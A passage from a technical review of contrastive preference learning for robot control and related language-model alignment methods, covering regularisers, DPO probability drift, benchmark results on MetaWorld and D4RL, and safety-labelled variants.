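The claim does hold when every state in the data has an unseen action, which is the case that matters most here. The unseen action can take the missing 0.2 of probability without affecting the loss. The probabilities of the recorded actions then only need to add up to 1 or less, and that condition is convex.

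*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for DPO with a single prompt. Adding the same constant to the score of every response changes none of the comparisons, so one can solve the problem without the constraint and normalise afterwards. The best policy is unique if the data cover every pair of responses. This shortcut doesn't work for CPL in general, because two segments can pass through different states, in which case the constants don't cancel. A neural network's loss also isn't convex in its weights, so these results don't guarantee that training finds a minimum.

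### Giving less weight to the rejected segment

Hejna and colleagues mainly rely on a regulariser that multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

loss = −Σ log logistic(α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) − λα Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻))

Contrastive preference learning adapts its regulariser from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023). That method scores a policy by how much closer its actions are to the preferred segment than to the rejected one. An and colleagues noticed that a policy could move equally far from both segments without lowering its score, and reduced the weight on the rejected segment to prevent this.

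With α at 1 and λ at 0.5, a comparison in the three-action example adds log(1 + √p/p) to the loss, where p is the probability the policy gives to each compared action. This is 0.88 when p is 0.5 and 1.43 when p is 0.1, so the policy that avoids the unseen action now has the lower loss, which breaks the tie.

The general proof is short. Let L⁺ and L⁻ be the discounted sums of log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected segments. The regularised loss for one comparison is

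log[1 + exp(α(λL⁻ − L⁺))]

Lowering both sums by δ leaves the ordinary CPL loss unchanged. In the regularised loss, it adds the positive amount αδ(1 − λ) to the exponent, so the loss increases. Hejna and colleagues state the result for two comparisons under one policy, but the same algebra applies to two policies and one comparison.

The regulariser builds in the assumption that unseen actions are bad, which researchers in offline reinforcement learning call pessimism. The assumption is sensible for a robot that learns only from recordings, because an unfamiliar action can lead to states where the policy has learned nothing useful. But the regulariser provides no information about the third action, so λ moves the policy away from that action even if it is the best one.

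The regulariser also adds a small bias where the data are complete. Suppose there are only two actions and raters prefer the first 75 per cent of the time. With α at 1, ordinary CPL gives the first action a probability of 0.75. With λ at 0.5, the loss is lowest when that probability is about 0.77. CPL's convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover the version of the loss used in most of the experiments.

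For the robot with commands of 0 and 1, a λ of 0.5 stops the recommendation at 2, which is still beyond the preferred command of 1. If the rejected command comes from a different state, however, the recommendation in that state can keep moving away from the rejected command until it reaches the limit of the robot's range.

### Imitation, reference policies and pretraining

Hejna and colleagues also tried adding a behaviour-cloning term, which penalises the policy for giving recorded actions a low probability:

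loss = CPL loss − β × (average of log π over the recorded actions)

They set β to 1. A third version replaces each log-probability with its log-ratio to a reference policy, as in DPO. The table gives the loss per comparison in the three-action example, with α = 1 and a reference policy that assigns equal probability to all three actions.

| Loss | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CPL | 0.69 | 0.69 |
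| CPL with λ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.43 |
| CPL with behaviour cloning | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| CPL with a reference policy | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Behaviour cloning breaks the tie, but it imitates rejected actions as well as preferred ones. Suppose the dataset contains two actions equally often and raters always prefer the first. With α and β at 1, the loss is lowest when the policy takes the rejected action a quarter of the time. The λ version would reduce that share to zero.

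A reference policy doesn't break the tie, because equal changes to two log-ratios cancel just as equal changes to two log-probabilities do. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* describes the reference policy as a regulariser, but with few comparisons the loss alone doesn't keep the learned policy close to the reference. Hejna and colleagues combined their reference policy with a λ of 0.75.

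Pretraining changes where training starts, and so which of the tied policies it is likely to reach, but leaves them tied. The team first trained each policy to imitate all the recorded segments, good and bad. This took 200,000 of the 500,000 training steps when the network received the state directly. Later work can start from a more capable policy. For example, *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) applies a variant of CPL to pretrained robot policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise. Its loss uses the error in that process instead of a log-probability.

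### What the ablations found

Hejna and colleagues varied α and λ on Drawer Open, a task in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer. CPL generally did well at every value they tried, but different settings could have improved their results, especially a λ other than the 0.5 they chose. They preferred the λ regulariser to the alternatives because it worked best in their experiments.

Pretraining helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The researchers suggest it helps where straying from the recorded behaviour is harmful. This seems plausible, since half of what the policy imitates may be behaviour that raters would reject.

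In another experiment with a fixed set of 5,000 segments, CPL improved on every task except Plate Slide as the number of comparisons per segment increased. More comparisons can't remove the basic ambiguity, because the segments contain 320,000 recorded actions but have at most 4,999 independent differences in score. The extra comparisons may help by ranking the segments more finely.

P-IQL, which learns a reward and then applies an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, benefited less from more comparisons per segment and sometimes got worse. On a door-opening task, its reward model fitted the data almost perfectly with 2 comparisons per segment but had a loss of about 0.16 with 16. The team had tuned all the methods on 10,000 comparisons and kept the same settings, so some of the decline may be due to poor tuning.

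Another test on Drawer Open varied segment length while keeping the number of segments fixed at 20,000 and the number of comparisons at 10,000. Longer segments also contain more recorded actions, so this test can't separate the effect of length from that of more data.

Memory use also grows in proportion to segment length. When the robot learned from camera images, the team cut the batch size from 96 comparisons to 48 or 32, and even 32 comparisons contain 4,096 images. A wrong discount factor (γ) also causes larger errors in longer segments. The team assumed a γ of 1 in its experiments. If a rater's γ were 0.99, the last of 64 steps should count only 53 per cent as much as the first. Hejna and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn γ from the comparisons.

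### The same drift in language models

Most of the evidence on where the probability goes comes from studies of DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, applied the three-action argument to DPO and two similar losses. They then built a small branching process with three actions at each step and trained a network on a single comparison. Training made both trajectories in the comparison less probable and moved a substantial share of the probability to trajectories absent from the data.

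Falling probabilities aren't always harmful. When the same team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, quality at first improved as the preferred summaries became less probable, and declined only later. Most models with a weak penalty for leaving the reference policy peaked in quality within the first quarter of the data.

Where the probability goes matters more. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a single DPO update can move probability to other answers, especially ones that were already likely. This can be dangerous. When *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained models to refuse unsafe requests, probability moved from the preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning, particularly when the two answers in a pair were similar. Removing similar pairs from the data prevented this.

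Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, trace the problem to having one equation for two unknown probabilities. In their example, the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the trained policy makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.0002, which gives the wrong ratio.) They therefore add a second equation. If the two probabilities must still add up to 0.03, for instance, the only solution is about 0.0286 and 0.0014.

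Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, use a similar penalty to preserve the pair's total probability, after adjusting for length. They also found that a few tokens account for much of the decline. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each answer typically lost about 10, making it some 22,000 times less probable. The penalty mainly reduced these extreme drops. It raised the model's scores, in relative terms, by more than 20 per cent on a test of answer quality and by more than 9 per cent on general benchmarks.

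Such corrections can weaken the preference signal. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *DPO-Shift* that raising the probability of preferred answers reduced the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected ones.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, account for unseen answers directly. They show that the DPO loss contains a hidden regulariser, which would keep the policy near the reference policy if it covered every possible answer. In practice, developers compute it only for the labelled pairs. Guo, Li and Chen restore the missing part by treating all unseen answers as a single answer, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers.

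In the three-action example with a uniform reference policy, this method and preserving the pair's total both leave every action at one third, whereas the λ regulariser reduces the third action's probability to zero. A developer who trusts the reference policy has reason to prefer keeping the third action at one third, while one whose robot could be damaged by an untested movement may prefer zero. Treating everything unseen as a single answer doesn't transfer directly to continuous motor commands, because a policy assigns them probability densities, and subtracting densities from 1 doesn't give the probability of all the other commands.

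## Results in simulated robot control

Hejna and colleagues introduced CPL in 2023 and tested it mainly on six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table. The six were moving an object between bins, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate to a goal and sweeping a puck into a hole. A formula labelled the comparisons according to regret, so the experiments test how well CPL learns from preferences that fit its assumption, but don't test whether human preferences fit it.

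### Mediocre behaviour with expert labels

For each task, the team trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that includes an entropy bonus, and stopped training when the policy succeeded about half the time. They then recorded 2,500 episodes of 250 steps, with random noise added to the actions. Success rates in these recordings ranged from 16 per cent for Button Press to 60 per cent for Drawer Open. The segments were 64 steps long.

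To label the segments, the researchers trained a second SAC agent until it always succeeded, and used its value estimates as V\*. They calculated each segment's regret from its start value, partial return and end value, as Knox and colleagues do for deterministic environments. Of the methods they tried, this one usually agreed best with the others.

An expert's value estimates can be poor for situations it rarely encounters, so the team included all the mediocre recordings in the second agent's training data. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), which uses CPL as its main baseline, skipped this step, so its labels may be noisier. Hejna and colleagues also had to modify MetaWorld to get good labels, for example by letting the agent see the goal's position, which the standard version hides.

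The experiments used two kinds of dataset. The sparse one had 20,000 segments in 10,000 pairs, so each segment appeared in only one comparison. The dense one had 2,500 segments and compared every possible pair, about 3.1 million in all. A formula can label that many pairs, but a person could not, since even a rater who never made mistakes would need roughly 25,000 comparisons just to put the 2,500 segments in order.

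### Scores from states and images

The main baseline was P-IQL, which fits a reward function to the comparisons and then applies implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL trains only on recorded steps, so it never has to estimate the value of an action that the data don't contain. It estimates what the better recorded actions are worth in each state, then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage. A simpler baseline, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones.

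The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is the average over the six tasks.

| Data and method | Bin Picking | Button Press | Door Open | Drawer Open | Plate Slide | Sweep Into | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, dense: SFT | 66.9 | 21.6 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| States, dense: P-IQL | 70.6 | 16.2 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.6 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| States, dense: CPL | 80.0 | 24.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
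| States, sparse: SFT | 67.0 | 21.4 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 41.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| States, sparse: P-IQL | 75.0 | 19.5 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 63.1 |
| States, sparse: CPL | 83.2 | 29.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |
| Images, dense: SFT | 74.7 | 20.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 44.5 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| Images, dense: P-IQL | 83.7 | 22.1 | 68.0 | 76.0 | 51.2 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Images, dense: CPL | 80.0 | 27.5 | 73.6 | 80.3 | 57.3 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
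| Images, sparse: SFT | 71.5 | 22.3 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 41.3 | 55.8 | 53.9 |
| Images, sparse: P-IQL | 80.0 | 27.2 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 54.8 | 72.5 | 64.9 |
| Images, sparse: CPL | 78.5 | 31.3 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 65.4 |

When the policy received the state directly, CPL scored higher than P-IQL in 11 of 12 cases. When it received images, CPL scored higher in 7 of 12, and the two methods scored about the same with sparse comparisons. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since each score is an average over only three or four training runs. For example, CPL's scores for Door Open from states have a margin of error of 7 to 9 points.

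CPL also outperformed a policy that imitated only the tenth of the episodes with the highest true reward, so CPL had learned to do more than copy the best recorded behaviour. The imitation policy succeeded 48 per cent of the time on average.

P-IQL did better from images than from states, while CPL did slightly worse. This is a little surprising, because one motive for removing reinforcement learning was that it struggles with inputs as large as camera images. Hejna and colleagues suggest that P-IQL benefited from data augmentation. They shifted the images at random during training, which helps a network estimate values and has no equivalent for a list of coordinates.

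"Contrastive Preference Learning: Learning from Human Feedback without RL" attributes CPL's larger lead over P-IQL on dense data to its contrastive loss, which can use many informative pairs for each segment. But CPL's average from states was about the same with dense and sparse data. The lead grew because P-IQL's average was 7 points lower with dense data. The dense dataset also had only an eighth as many segments, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the harm of less recorded behaviour.

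During training, the team regularly ran 25 test episodes, averaged the results over eight neighbouring checkpoints and all the runs, and reported the highest point on the resulting curve. They used the peak because supervised methods such as CPL can overfit if training continues, whereas methods like P-IQL settle slowly. To match these scores, a developer would therefore need to know when to stop training. Finding that point in a simulator only takes more test episodes, but on a physical robot those episodes could be expensive.

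### Computing cost and the comparison with PPO

CPL's advantage over P-IQL is clearer in training time and model size than in success rate. Training for 200,000 steps from images on one graphics card took 16.5 hours with P-IQL and 10.2 hours with CPL. P-IQL had 9.6 million parameters and CPL had 2.1 million, because P-IQL trains a reward function, two kinds of value function and a policy, while CPL trains only the policy. CPL needs less computation even on tasks where the two methods succeed equally often.

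The team also tested PPO on state observations, with a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy. Its success rate averaged 60 per cent with either dataset. It beat CPL on Bin Picking with dense comparisons, and on Door Open and Plate Slide with sparse ones.

PPO can't learn from recordings alone, so it had 3.84 million extra steps of practice, which should have given it an advantage in this comparison. But PPO was very sensitive to the size of the penalty, and it worked only after the researchers restricted the learned reward to values between 0 and 1 and forced the policy to stay fairly random. Its scores may therefore reflect how hard it was to tune as much as what it could achieve with that much practice.

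### What regret labels do for the baseline

P-IQL was designed for raters who judge by partial return, but the labels here were computed from regret, so a regret-based method might seem certain to win.

However, P-IQL then learns an estimate of A\*, which Knox and colleagues found easier to learn from than the true reward. Hejna and colleagues therefore argue that regret labels should improve P-IQL's performance. The constant errors that can stop an agent from finishing a task also matter less here, because every episode has the same length.

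The argument removes only part of CPL's advantage. Errors in P-IQL's estimate of A\* can build up in its value functions. CPL also matches the labels more closely, because they came from an agent trained with an entropy bonus and CPL's derivation assumes the same kind of optimal policy. A fuller test would have included labels based on partial return, to see how much CPL's performance drops when preferences don't follow regret as it assumes.

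### Human labels for walking and hopping

The 2023 team also tried CPL on human preferences that other researchers had gathered for D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour for offline reinforcement learning. The simulated robots were a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper, each with two datasets. The "medium-expert" dataset had 100 human comparisons and mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. The "medium-replay" dataset had 500 and came from an agent that was still learning.

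Because they had so few comparisons, the researchers added a step from An and colleagues. They trained a network to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. The network didn't score individual actions, so it wasn't a reward function.

The scores in the table are normalised so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets about 100. Preference Transformer is a two-stage method. It first learns the reward with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and then trains a policy with IQL.

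| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL won by about 20 points on one hopper dataset and lost by 23 to 28 points on one walker dataset. On average it came second, scoring 85, compared with 88 for Preference Transformer and 80 for P-IQL.

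Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walker preferences may not have followed the regret model, because the people who collected them said that a single user had labelled the clips by rules planned in advance. That could explain the poor result, but the team didn't test it, for example by checking which preference model fitted those labels better. Developers often give raters rules to follow, so if CPL works badly whenever the rules don't amount to regret, developers would need to check whether theirs do before choosing CPL.

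The experiment isn't a pure test of CPL either, because most of its labels came from the prediction network. A poor result could be due to that network, the policy loss or the rater.

### A rerun and a physical robot

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) have since used the published code to repeat the experiment on four MetaWorld tasks, with the original recordings and correct labels, in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*. CPL succeeded 87 per cent of the time on Drawer Open, 84 on Sweep Into, 57 on Plate Slide and 85 on Door Open. All four figures are slightly higher than the original ones for states with sparse comparisons. This confirms that the code produces the reported results, but it doesn't test the method on new data.

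PLARE keeps the CPL loss but gets its labels from Gemini, a model that can interpret images. Gemini received three frames from each of the two segments in a pair, along with a short description of the task. It described and compared the segments, then converted its answer into a preference. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about ten hours.

Gemini's answers were correct for 81 per cent of the Plate Slide pairs and about 70 per cent of the pairs in the other tasks. The next table shows the effect of these errors. RL-VLM-F is a two-stage method that learned from the same Gemini labels using a reward model and IQL.

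| Task | CPL loss, correct labels | CPL loss, Gemini labels | RL-VLM-F, Gemini labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 87.0 | 84.9 | 67.4 |
| Sweep Into | 84.0 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| Plate Slide | 57.0 | 58.7 | 49.0 |
| Door Open | 85.0 | 70.9 | 65.2 |

Wrong labels did little harm on Drawer Open and Plate Slide but lowered the success rate by 14 points on Door Open and 19 on Sweep Into. With the same labels, the CPL loss still did better than the two-stage method on three tasks and about equally well on the fourth. Gemini was not asked to judge by regret, so the loss can evidently be useful even when its assumption holds only roughly.

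Some of PLARE's lead may come from tuning. Luu and colleagues found that discarding the pairs Gemini labeled as ties helped. They also tried four rates of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting, and reported the best setting for each task. They acknowledge that RL-VLM-F's reward model probably needed more tuning for offline data.

They also used PLARE to train a physical Sawyer arm with seven joints to lift a banana from a plate and to open a drawer. A person controlled the arm by keyboard for 100 episodes, about 60 per cent of which succeeded, and Gemini labelled 1,000 pairs of segments. On both tasks, PLARE succeeded more often than the three other methods, all of which used IQL. This shows that the loss can train a working policy for a real arm, but ten trials per method are too few to show how reliable such a policy is. The preferences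 also still came from a model rather than a person.

### Fewer comparisons and mixed demonstrators

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *PAWS*. They gave each method only 50 or 500 comparisons, on ten MetaWorld tasks. For each task, they took equal shares of the recordings from four policies, ranging from poor to good, to imitate demonstrators with different levels of skill.

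The team computed the labels from the log-probabilities that the best of these policies gave to the recorded actions. This uses the same identity between advantages and log-probabilities as CPL, so the labels should have suited CPL well. In a separate test, ten people not involved in the research each compared 50 pairs for two of the tasks. The team trained one policy per person with each method.

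The table gives average success rates in per cent. Inverse preference learning fits an action-value function directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward network.

| Method | 50 computed labels | 500 computed labels | Button Press, human labels | Door Open, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2 | 57.3 | 44.7 | 73.6 |
| Inverse preference learning | 45.7 | 59.8 | 47.8 | 76.2 |
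| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| CPL with a reference policy | 42.1 | 67.3 | 49.0 | 54.8 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 | 53.2 | 64.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 | 86.0 |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 | 57.2 | 82.2 |

With 500 computed labels, CPL ranked fifth of the eight methods, slightly behind P-IQL. It had the highest score on Button Press and Drawer Open, but was at least 10 points behind P-IQL on Door Open, Faucet Close, Peg Insert Side and Window Close. With 50 labels, it ranked seventh and did worse than imitating all the recorded behaviour.

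With the human labels for Door Open, CPL again did worse than imitation, by a larger margin of 18 points. The main cause may be the shortage of comparisons, since CPL was also 12 points behind imitation on that task with 50 computed labels. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the ten people departed from the regret model.

CPL did no better on four simulated walking and running robots. With 50 comparisons, it scored below behaviour cloning on all four. With 500, it still scored lower on three, while P-IQL clearly beat behaviour cloning on three.

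PAWS, the method that did best, also assumes the regret model. It learns an advantage for each step, adds these up over a segment, and imitates the whole segment with a weight that grows exponentially with the total. All the actions in a segment therefore get the same weight, however good or bad they are individually.

The reason for this design is that a comparison constrains only the totals. A segment's total of −4 could come from two bad mistakes or four smaller ones. Unlimited comparisons would show which actions lowered the total, but 500 may not. When Taranovic and colleagues used the same learned advantages to weight each action separately, the average success rate with 500 comparisons fell from 78 per cent to 67 with the simple network and 63 with the transformer. CPL's loss also depends on totals, so it may have the same ambiguity, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

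The ranking also depends on where the recordings came from. A single weight per segment works well if the same policy, good or bad, produced the whole segment. Taranovic and colleagues expect a separate weight for each action to work better when the quality of the actions varies at random within a segment, as in the 2023 recordings, where the noise affected each action separately. They also ran CPL with its original recommended settings, which its developers had chosen for much larger datasets.

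### Preferences with safety labels

The CPL loss is also used in methods for safe behaviour. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (December 2025) covers tasks in which better performance may be more dangerous. For example, a car that crosses a junction quickly performs better than a slow one, but it may also nearly hit another car. In the paper's method, PreSa, raters therefore choose the segment that does the task better and separately mark each segment as safe or unsafe.

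PreSa learns from the preferences with the reference-policy version of the CPL loss. For the safety labels, it gives each segment a score

ψ(σ) = β Σ γᵗ log[π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)]

where β sets the scale. It then compares this score with the average score z of the recorded segments:

P(σ is safe) = logistic(ψ(σ) − z)

If the average score is 0.5 and a segment scores 2.5, the segment's predicted probability of being safe is logistic(2), or 88 per cent. If a rater has marked that segment as unsafe, training must make the segment's actions less probable. Training must minimise the CPL loss while keeping the average probability of the correct safety labels at δ or above. PreSa automatically adjusts the relative weight of these two goals during training.

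The researchers tested PreSa on simulated robots and cars that have to avoid hazards or keep to a speed limit. They used 10,000 pairs of segments per task and computed all the labels. In their main results, PreSa kept its safety costs within the limit on 14 of 17 tasks, while a two-stage method that learned separate reward and cost functions did so on only 5. But PreSa's policies were more cautious and earned less reward on average. On four tasks with simulated balls and drones, the average reward was 0.28 for PreSa and 0.53 for the two-stage method, on a scale set by the lowest and highest returns in the benchmark.

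The threshold δ controls the trade-off between reward and cost. On a task in which a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, below the limit of 1, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

The computed preferences didn't follow the regret model. Calculating advantages would have required training an expert for every task, so the researchers used each segment's total reward, or partial return, instead. They justify this by noting that A\* is a reshaped version of the reward with the same optimal policy. But two functions can have the same optimal policy and still rank segments differently. The results therefore show that a CPL-style loss can be useful with partial return labels, but they aren't evidence about raters who judge by regret.

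A smaller experiment used human feedback on two driving tasks, a junction and a U-turn. People gave the two kinds of feedback that PreSa needs, plus a "general preference" based on both performance and safety. The researchers trained ordinary CPL on the general preferences, and human judges evaluated the policies without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | Junction: task completion | Junction: safe | U-turn: task completion | U-turn: safe |
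|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 1.00 | 87% | 1.00 | 83% |
| CPL, general preferences | 0.95 | 80% | 0.87 | 73% |
| Two-stage method | 0.92 | 70% | 0.82 | 55% |

Task completion scores are relative to PreSa's. CPL came second of three on every measure, ahead of a method that had separate safety labels. CPL's lower results than PreSa's suggest that asking for one overall preference reveals less about safety than asking about safety directly. But the difference is small. With 10 trajectories from each of three training runs, 87 and 80 per cent are only two trajectories apart.

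### Safety that a crowd has in common

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, from May 2026, aims to learn a safety rule from raters' preferences, without separate safety labels, and apply it to a new task whose reward function doesn't include safety. The raters have different goals but agree on what is dangerous. For example, one may want a robot to run fast and another may want it to stand still, but neither wants it to enter a forbidden area.

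The researchers learn a collection of behaviours, or skills, that the raters would approve of. They do not fit a single reward function to everyone's answers and add it to the reward for the new task, because that function would also contain the raters' personal goals, especially those of whoever gave the most answers. An encoder network converts a batch of comparisons from one rater into a short list of numbers, z, that summarises that rater's goal. The policy receives z along with the state, so each value of z gives a different skill. A second policy then learns the new task by choosing a value of z at every step. Since every skill should avoid what all the raters consider dangerous, the combination should avoid it as well.

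One version, Safe-VPL, learns the skills through a reward function and IQL, which requires recorded trajectories as well as the comparisons. The other, Safe-CPL, learns them from the comparisons alone, using the CPL loss. The researchers tested both on six simulated tasks and trained the second policy on recorded data. In the table, a reward of 1 is what a method with access to the true safety signal achieves, and a cost of 1 is the cost of ignoring safety.

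| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one learned reward, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Both versions avoided nearly all the violations and lost little reward compared with the method that had the true safety signal. Safe-CPL earned more reward than Safe-VPL with a swimming robot (0.99 against 0.88) but less with a four-legged one (0.76 against 0.90), differences that the averages hide. These differences don't isolate the effect of the CPL loss, because each version received labels that suited it, based on optimal advantages for Safe-CPL and total rewards for Safe-VPL.

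The skill-based method was also less affected by imbalance in the amount of data from different groups of raters. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the method's average reward and cost changed by less than 0.02. Methods that added a learned reward got worse by at least 0.1.

All of these raters were simulated, and they never disagreed about what was dangerous. When the researchers reversed some of the answers at random, the agents did their tasks about as well but broke the safety rules more often. Human raters would probably make similar errors and also disagree about which risks are acceptable.

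## Measuring regret against the policy that produced the segment

When CPL scores an action, it assumes that the rater imagines the best possible behaviour afterwards, even if the agent in the clip could never manage it. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (PPL, ICML 2025) argues that CPL therefore treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it, and so misinterprets data from weaker policies. It proposes a regret that depends on how the agent in the clip would actually continue.

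### The novice and the short cut

Suppose a driver at a fork can take the main road or a shortcut. The main road is worth 10 to any driver. The shortcut is worth 20 to an expert, but a novice gets lost there and receives 0. Each segment ends just after the turn.

In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, the regret of an action is V\* − Q\*, so the short cut has a regret of 0 and the main road a regret of 10, whoever is driving. PPL replaces Q\* with the value of the action if the behaviour policy, the one that produced the segment, stays in control. Writing π_b for that policy and Q_b for its action values,

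behaviour-policy regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q_b(s, a)

| Clip | Regret | Behaviour-policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| Expert takes the short cut | 0 | 0 |
| Expert takes the main road | 10 | 10 |
| Novice takes the short cut | 0 | 20 |
| Novice takes the main road | 10 | 10 |

A rater who judges by behaviour-policy regret prefers the short cut for the expert and the main road for the novice. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each comparison, CPL fits them best with a policy that takes each road half the time, although an optimal driver would always take the short cut. PPL calls this problem likelihood mismatch. If the learner has no record of who was driving, it attributes the conflicting answers to chance in the environment.

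The objection concerns the rater more than the data. CPL can learn from any source of data, not just an optimal policy, and Hejna and colleagues list this as one of its main benefits. But it requires raters to judge an action by what was still achievable afterwards. A rater who does this prefers the short cut in the novice's clips too, so the answers never conflict.

### A log-probability and a future divergence

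CPL avoids estimating advantages because it can replace them with log-probabilities. PPL needs a similar replacement for V\* − Q_b. As in CPL, the values include entropy bonuses and π\* is the soft-optimal policy. The regret has two parts:

V\*(s) − Q_b(s, a) = [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] + [Q\*(s, a) − Q_b(s, a)]

The first bracket is −α log π\*(a|s), by the identity behind CPL. The second is the cost of leaving the behaviour policy in control after the action. The immediate reward cancels, which leaves the difference in the value of the next state:

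Q\*(s, a) − Q_b(s, a) = γ E[V\*(s′) − V_b(s′)]

The behaviour policy loses value in s′ in two ways. It chooses its next action with the wrong probabilities, which costs α KL(π_b‖π\*). It also stays in control after that action, which costs another Q\* − Q_b, averaged over the actions it might take. Replacing that second cost in the same way, again and again, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Q_b(s, a) = α E[γ KL₁ + γ² KL₂ + γ³ KL₃ + …]

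where KLₗ is the divergence between the two policies in the state reached l steps later, and the average is over the futures that the behaviour policy produces. If D(s, a) stands for this expected sum, then

behaviour-policy regret(s, a) = −α log π\*(a|s) + α D(s, a)

The formula contains no rewards or values, so a learner can replace π\* with a trainable policy, as CPL does. If the behaviour policy is soft-optimal, D is zero and only CPL's term remains.

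In the corridor with α and γ at 1, suppose the coin-tosser goes right in cell 3. From cell 4, it will visit each of the five cells twice on average before it reaches the goal. The divergences in cells 0 to 4 are 0.04, 0.20, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.31, and twice their sum is about 2.25. This matches the difference in cell 4's value, which is −0.82 under the soft-optimal policy and −3.07 under the coin-tosser's. Adding 0.18 for the action itself gives a regret of 2.43. If the soft-optimal agent goes left in cell 3, its regret is only 1.81, so the model ranks this mistake above the coin-tosser's good move.

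Adding up this regret over a segment also counts the same future more than once. Without entropy bonuses, the coin-tosser's value is −18 in cell 3 and −10 in cell 4. When it walks from cell 2 to cell 4, its two steps have regrets of 16 and 9, or 25 in total. But walking those two steps and then tossing coins takes 12 steps on average, only 9 more than the best route. Optimal advantages don't have this problem, because each mistake counts only at the step where the agent makes it.

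### What the dataset has to contain

Computing D exactly would mean running the behaviour policy from every recorded state. PPL instead treats the next L recorded actions as a sample of the future and averages over them:

D ≈ (1/L) Σ log[π_b(a|s)/π(a|s)]

where π is the policy in training and the sum runs over those L steps. With L at 0, the method is CPL.

The dataset therefore has to include a policy label, the probability that the source policy gave to each recorded action. Developers can easily store this when their own policies produce the data, but old recordings usually lack it. For these, PPL assumes that the source policy would always have taken the recorded action, so the logarithm of the action's probability is zero.

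This substitute turns PPL into a reweighted version of CPL. Each action's log-probability counts once for its own step and 1/L times for each of up to L earlier steps. If L is 10, the first action has a weight of 1, the second 1.1, and every action from the eleventh onwards 2. Adding the true labels to the formula above only shifts the difference between two scores by a fixed amount, because training can't change the source's probabilities. The labels matter more in a version in the paper's appendix that compares full action distributions, because there they show the source policy's whole distribution over actions as well as the action it took.

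### Data from one policy and from two

The PPL team used the six MetaWorld tasks from the CPL experiments. They had two sets of recordings, one from a policy that succeeded about half the time and another that mixed these with recordings from a policy that succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks.

| Recordings | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
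|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense comparisons | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One policy, sparse comparisons | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Two policies, dense comparisons | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Two policies, sparse comparisons | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

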